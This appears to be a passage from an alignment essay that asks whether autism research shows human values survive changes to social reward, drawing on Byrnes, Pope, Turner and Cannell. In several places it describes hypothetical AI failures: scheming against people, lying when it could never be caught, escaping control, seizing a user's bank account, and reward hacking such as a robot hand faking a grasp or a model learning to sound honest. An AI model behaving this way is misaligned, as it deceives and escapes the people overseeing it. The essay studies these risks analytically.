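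On the desire-first route, programmers would make confusion unpleasant for the AI and understanding delightful. These are not moral motives, and any AI with goals would have practical reasons to avoid confusion. But Byrnes thinks that, combined with Approval Reward, they could develop into pride in being honest and clear with people. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read widely, work out how people could protect themselves from dangerous AI, and explain the options to them, even if they didn't like what they heard. Byrnes based this temperament on his own, and the proposal is not about autism.

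If he is right, a reward unconnected with other people can help produce a social virtue, which somewhat supports the idea that different rewards can lead to the same value. The support is slight, because the process still requires Approval Reward and his main evidence is his own experience.

Byrnes writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, although the alternatives seem worse to him. The AI might give bad advice or none. It might give good advice that people ignore, especially if it's unpleasant. It might tell people what they want to hear after all, or scheme against them. If it cared too much about the future, it might escape and act by itself, and if it cared too little, it wouldn't focus on what mattered. It could also sympathise with the wrong things, and be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears.

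Byrnes is also unsure how strong Sympathy Reward should be. If it were overwhelmingly strong, the AI would pursue human pleasure whatever the consequences, and if it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. He reasons that some range in between should work, but he doesn't know where it is or how wide. Value robustness, in this case, is the width of that range. Studies of autistic people could at most show that the range extends a little below the typical human strength, and only for a mind that is otherwise human and had a human upbringing.

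### What autistic people and an AI do not share

An autistic child with weak social reward still has most of what other children have. She feels pain, so she knows from experience what being hurt is like. On Chevallier's account, her attachment to her parents is typical. Her body gets hungry, tired and ill, and for years she depends on other people to look after her. Adults talk to her, comfort her and correct her, and she grows up with a language and a culture full of other people's views about right and wrong.

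Some of these, such as pain, could matter more than the social reward that autism alters. In Byrnes's account of sympathy, the brain responds to another person's feelings with circuits that have learned from its own feelings, so an AI that never felt anything like pain might lack the basis for sympathy. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers giving the AI human-like emotions, or having programmers search its learned model of people for the concepts of human emotions and connect those to its reward. Byrnes leans towards the second option, but nobody has a detailed model of human emotions to guide the search.

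An AI may share some of a child's language and culture, because it can read. It is much less likely to share a child's dependence on caregivers, and it may think far faster than anyone who could correct it. In Pope's scheme, values depend on R, L and E, and all three might be different in an AI. Even if autism changed only R and did not change V, that would not show what happens to V when R, L and E all change together.

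Nobody in the studies had overwhelming power over other people, either. A person who lies usually risks being caught by people who can shame him, sack him or stop speaking to him. Suppose a lie brings a gain g, the chance of being caught is p and the penalty is c. Someone who considers only the consequences for himself will lie if g is greater than p × c. If the penalty is 100 times the gain, a 2% chance of being caught will deter him, but a chance of one in 10,000 will not. An AI much more intelligent than the people around it might always face a chance as small as the second.

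Byrnes notes that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that a mind that knew it could never be caught would not share his honesty. But he also dislikes lying to people who wouldn't mind, and he hardly cares about annoying someone by disagreeing when he is confident that he is right, so he concludes that pride in honesty is the more important motive. He thinks such a motive can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

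The autistic participants who privately refused money from a bad cause provide some evidence for motives of this kind, but the stakes were small and the participants had no power over the experimenter.

A commenter raised the same worry about shard theory. The commenter suggested that people become cooperative because they live among others whose reactions they can't ignore, and that a more powerful being could ignore them. Turner replied that the reactions matter only because they produce reward in the brain, and that designers could give an AI the same rewards without being its equals. That may explain how an AI could acquire cooperative values, but not why it would keep them once it had enough power to choose its own rewards.

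### Why a small change tells us little about a large one

The change in reward in autism is also partial. In an invented example, suppose that social reward, measured perfectly, was 0.5 standard deviations lower in autistic people than in non-autistic people, while concern for others was only 0.1 standard deviations lower. If the difference in reward caused the difference in concern, concern would fall by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of lost reward, which sounds reassuring.

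The researchers' results don't show what would happen to concern for others if social reward were removed altogether. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, not how far the average person is from having no social reward. Suppose that distance is five standard deviations. The table gives two relations between social reward and concern that fit the results equally well. In one, concern falls steadily as social reward decreases. In the other, a child needs a minimum level of social reward, three standard deviations below average, to start paying attention to other people's feelings.

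| Social reward compared with the average | Change in concern: steady relation | Change in concern: threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 lower | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 lower | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 lower (none at all) | −1.0 | Concern never develops |

Vitamin C has a threshold of this kind. Eating somewhat less than average doesn't make a person ill, but eating none causes scurvy.

If social reward follows a bell curve, only about 0.6% of the autistic group in this example would fall below the threshold, too few to noticeably affect the group's average. Researchers would have to look specifically for people with extremely low social reward, and may find that no one lacks it completely.

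An AI's designers can also add rewards that no human has. Byrnes gave Cannell the example of Alice, who wants to get rich and builds an AI that gets reward from curiosity and from increases in her bank balance. Cannell called this obviously disastrous, because the AI's best strategy would be to take control of the account and stop needing Alice. Byrnes agreed, but thought there was a good chance somebody would try it. Human variation in social reward can't provide a natural experiment for this reward function.

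### The best reply on behalf of the argument

Defenders can answer that removing social reward is the wrong comparison, because a sensible designer would copy human rewards as closely as possible and get some of them slightly wrong. Human variation is good evidence about whether such small errors would ruin the result. If values depended on exact settings, ordinary genetic differences would regularly produce children with bizarre values, and they don't seem to.

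This reply is strengthened by the fact that people differ in many drives at once. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* guesses that there are around 30 separate innate social reactions. If their strengths varied independently, a typical person would be about 5.5 (√30) standard deviations from the average person overall, but still quite close to average on most individual reactions. The billions of people in Pope's argument would then have a wide range of combinations of drives.

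Turner adds that humans are the only known minds with human values, and that they acquired them partly through reward. Anyone who claims that reward can't produce acceptable values has to explain why it has done so in people.

The reply makes it plausible that values don't require perfect precision. It is less convincing about the mistakes programmers make. Natural selection has removed many of the worst genetic errors over a very long time, whereas a programmer can put a minus sign in the wrong place, or write a detector for people that also responds to dolls. Such a mistake could put one drive far outside the human range even if the other 29 were perfect.

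A small error may also matter more as an AI becomes more powerful. Cannell has suggested building an AI to maximise humanity's empowerment. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* objects that friendship and empowerment usually go together, because friends help each other, but that a very capable AI would look for cases where they don't. It might find that contracts enforced by software coordinate people better than trust does, and then remove people's capacity for friendship. Cannell replied that the AI would also have a model of what people value in the short term and a cautious idea of how far it could change them. His design would then depend on getting those additions right.

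Designers might not need to reproduce human values at all. *how human like do safe ai motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need only lead to safe behaviour in every dangerous situation it actually meets. The essay acknowledges that this leaves some concerns unanswered, including that an AI with long-term goals could find a harmful plan that its other principles permit. If its main claim is right, the robustness of human values matters less to AI safety, and evidence from autism can't show whether other motives would be safe.

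### Learning from reward and learning from text

Current language models learn much of what they know about morality without being rewarded for it. Developers first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use rewards to adjust how it behaves. By the time the rewards begin, the model has already learned what people consider cruel from novels, court reports and arguments, so changing the reward function at that stage won't prevent that learning.

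Reward can still affect what a model does with that knowledge. In one well-known case, people rewarded a robot hand when it seemed to have grasped an object, and it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A language model whose raters reward honest-sounding answers could similarly learn to sound honest, as Byrnes fears an AI would with Hugh. It might understand honesty very well from its training text and use that understanding to work out what Hugh will believe.

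The argument from autism therefore applies most directly to agents that start with little knowledge of people and learn their goals mainly through reward, like the brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines. A language model that developers later train with rewards for completing long tasks is an intermediate case. It starts with human concepts, but as this later training makes up a larger share of the total, the model's goals may depend more on exactly what developers reward.
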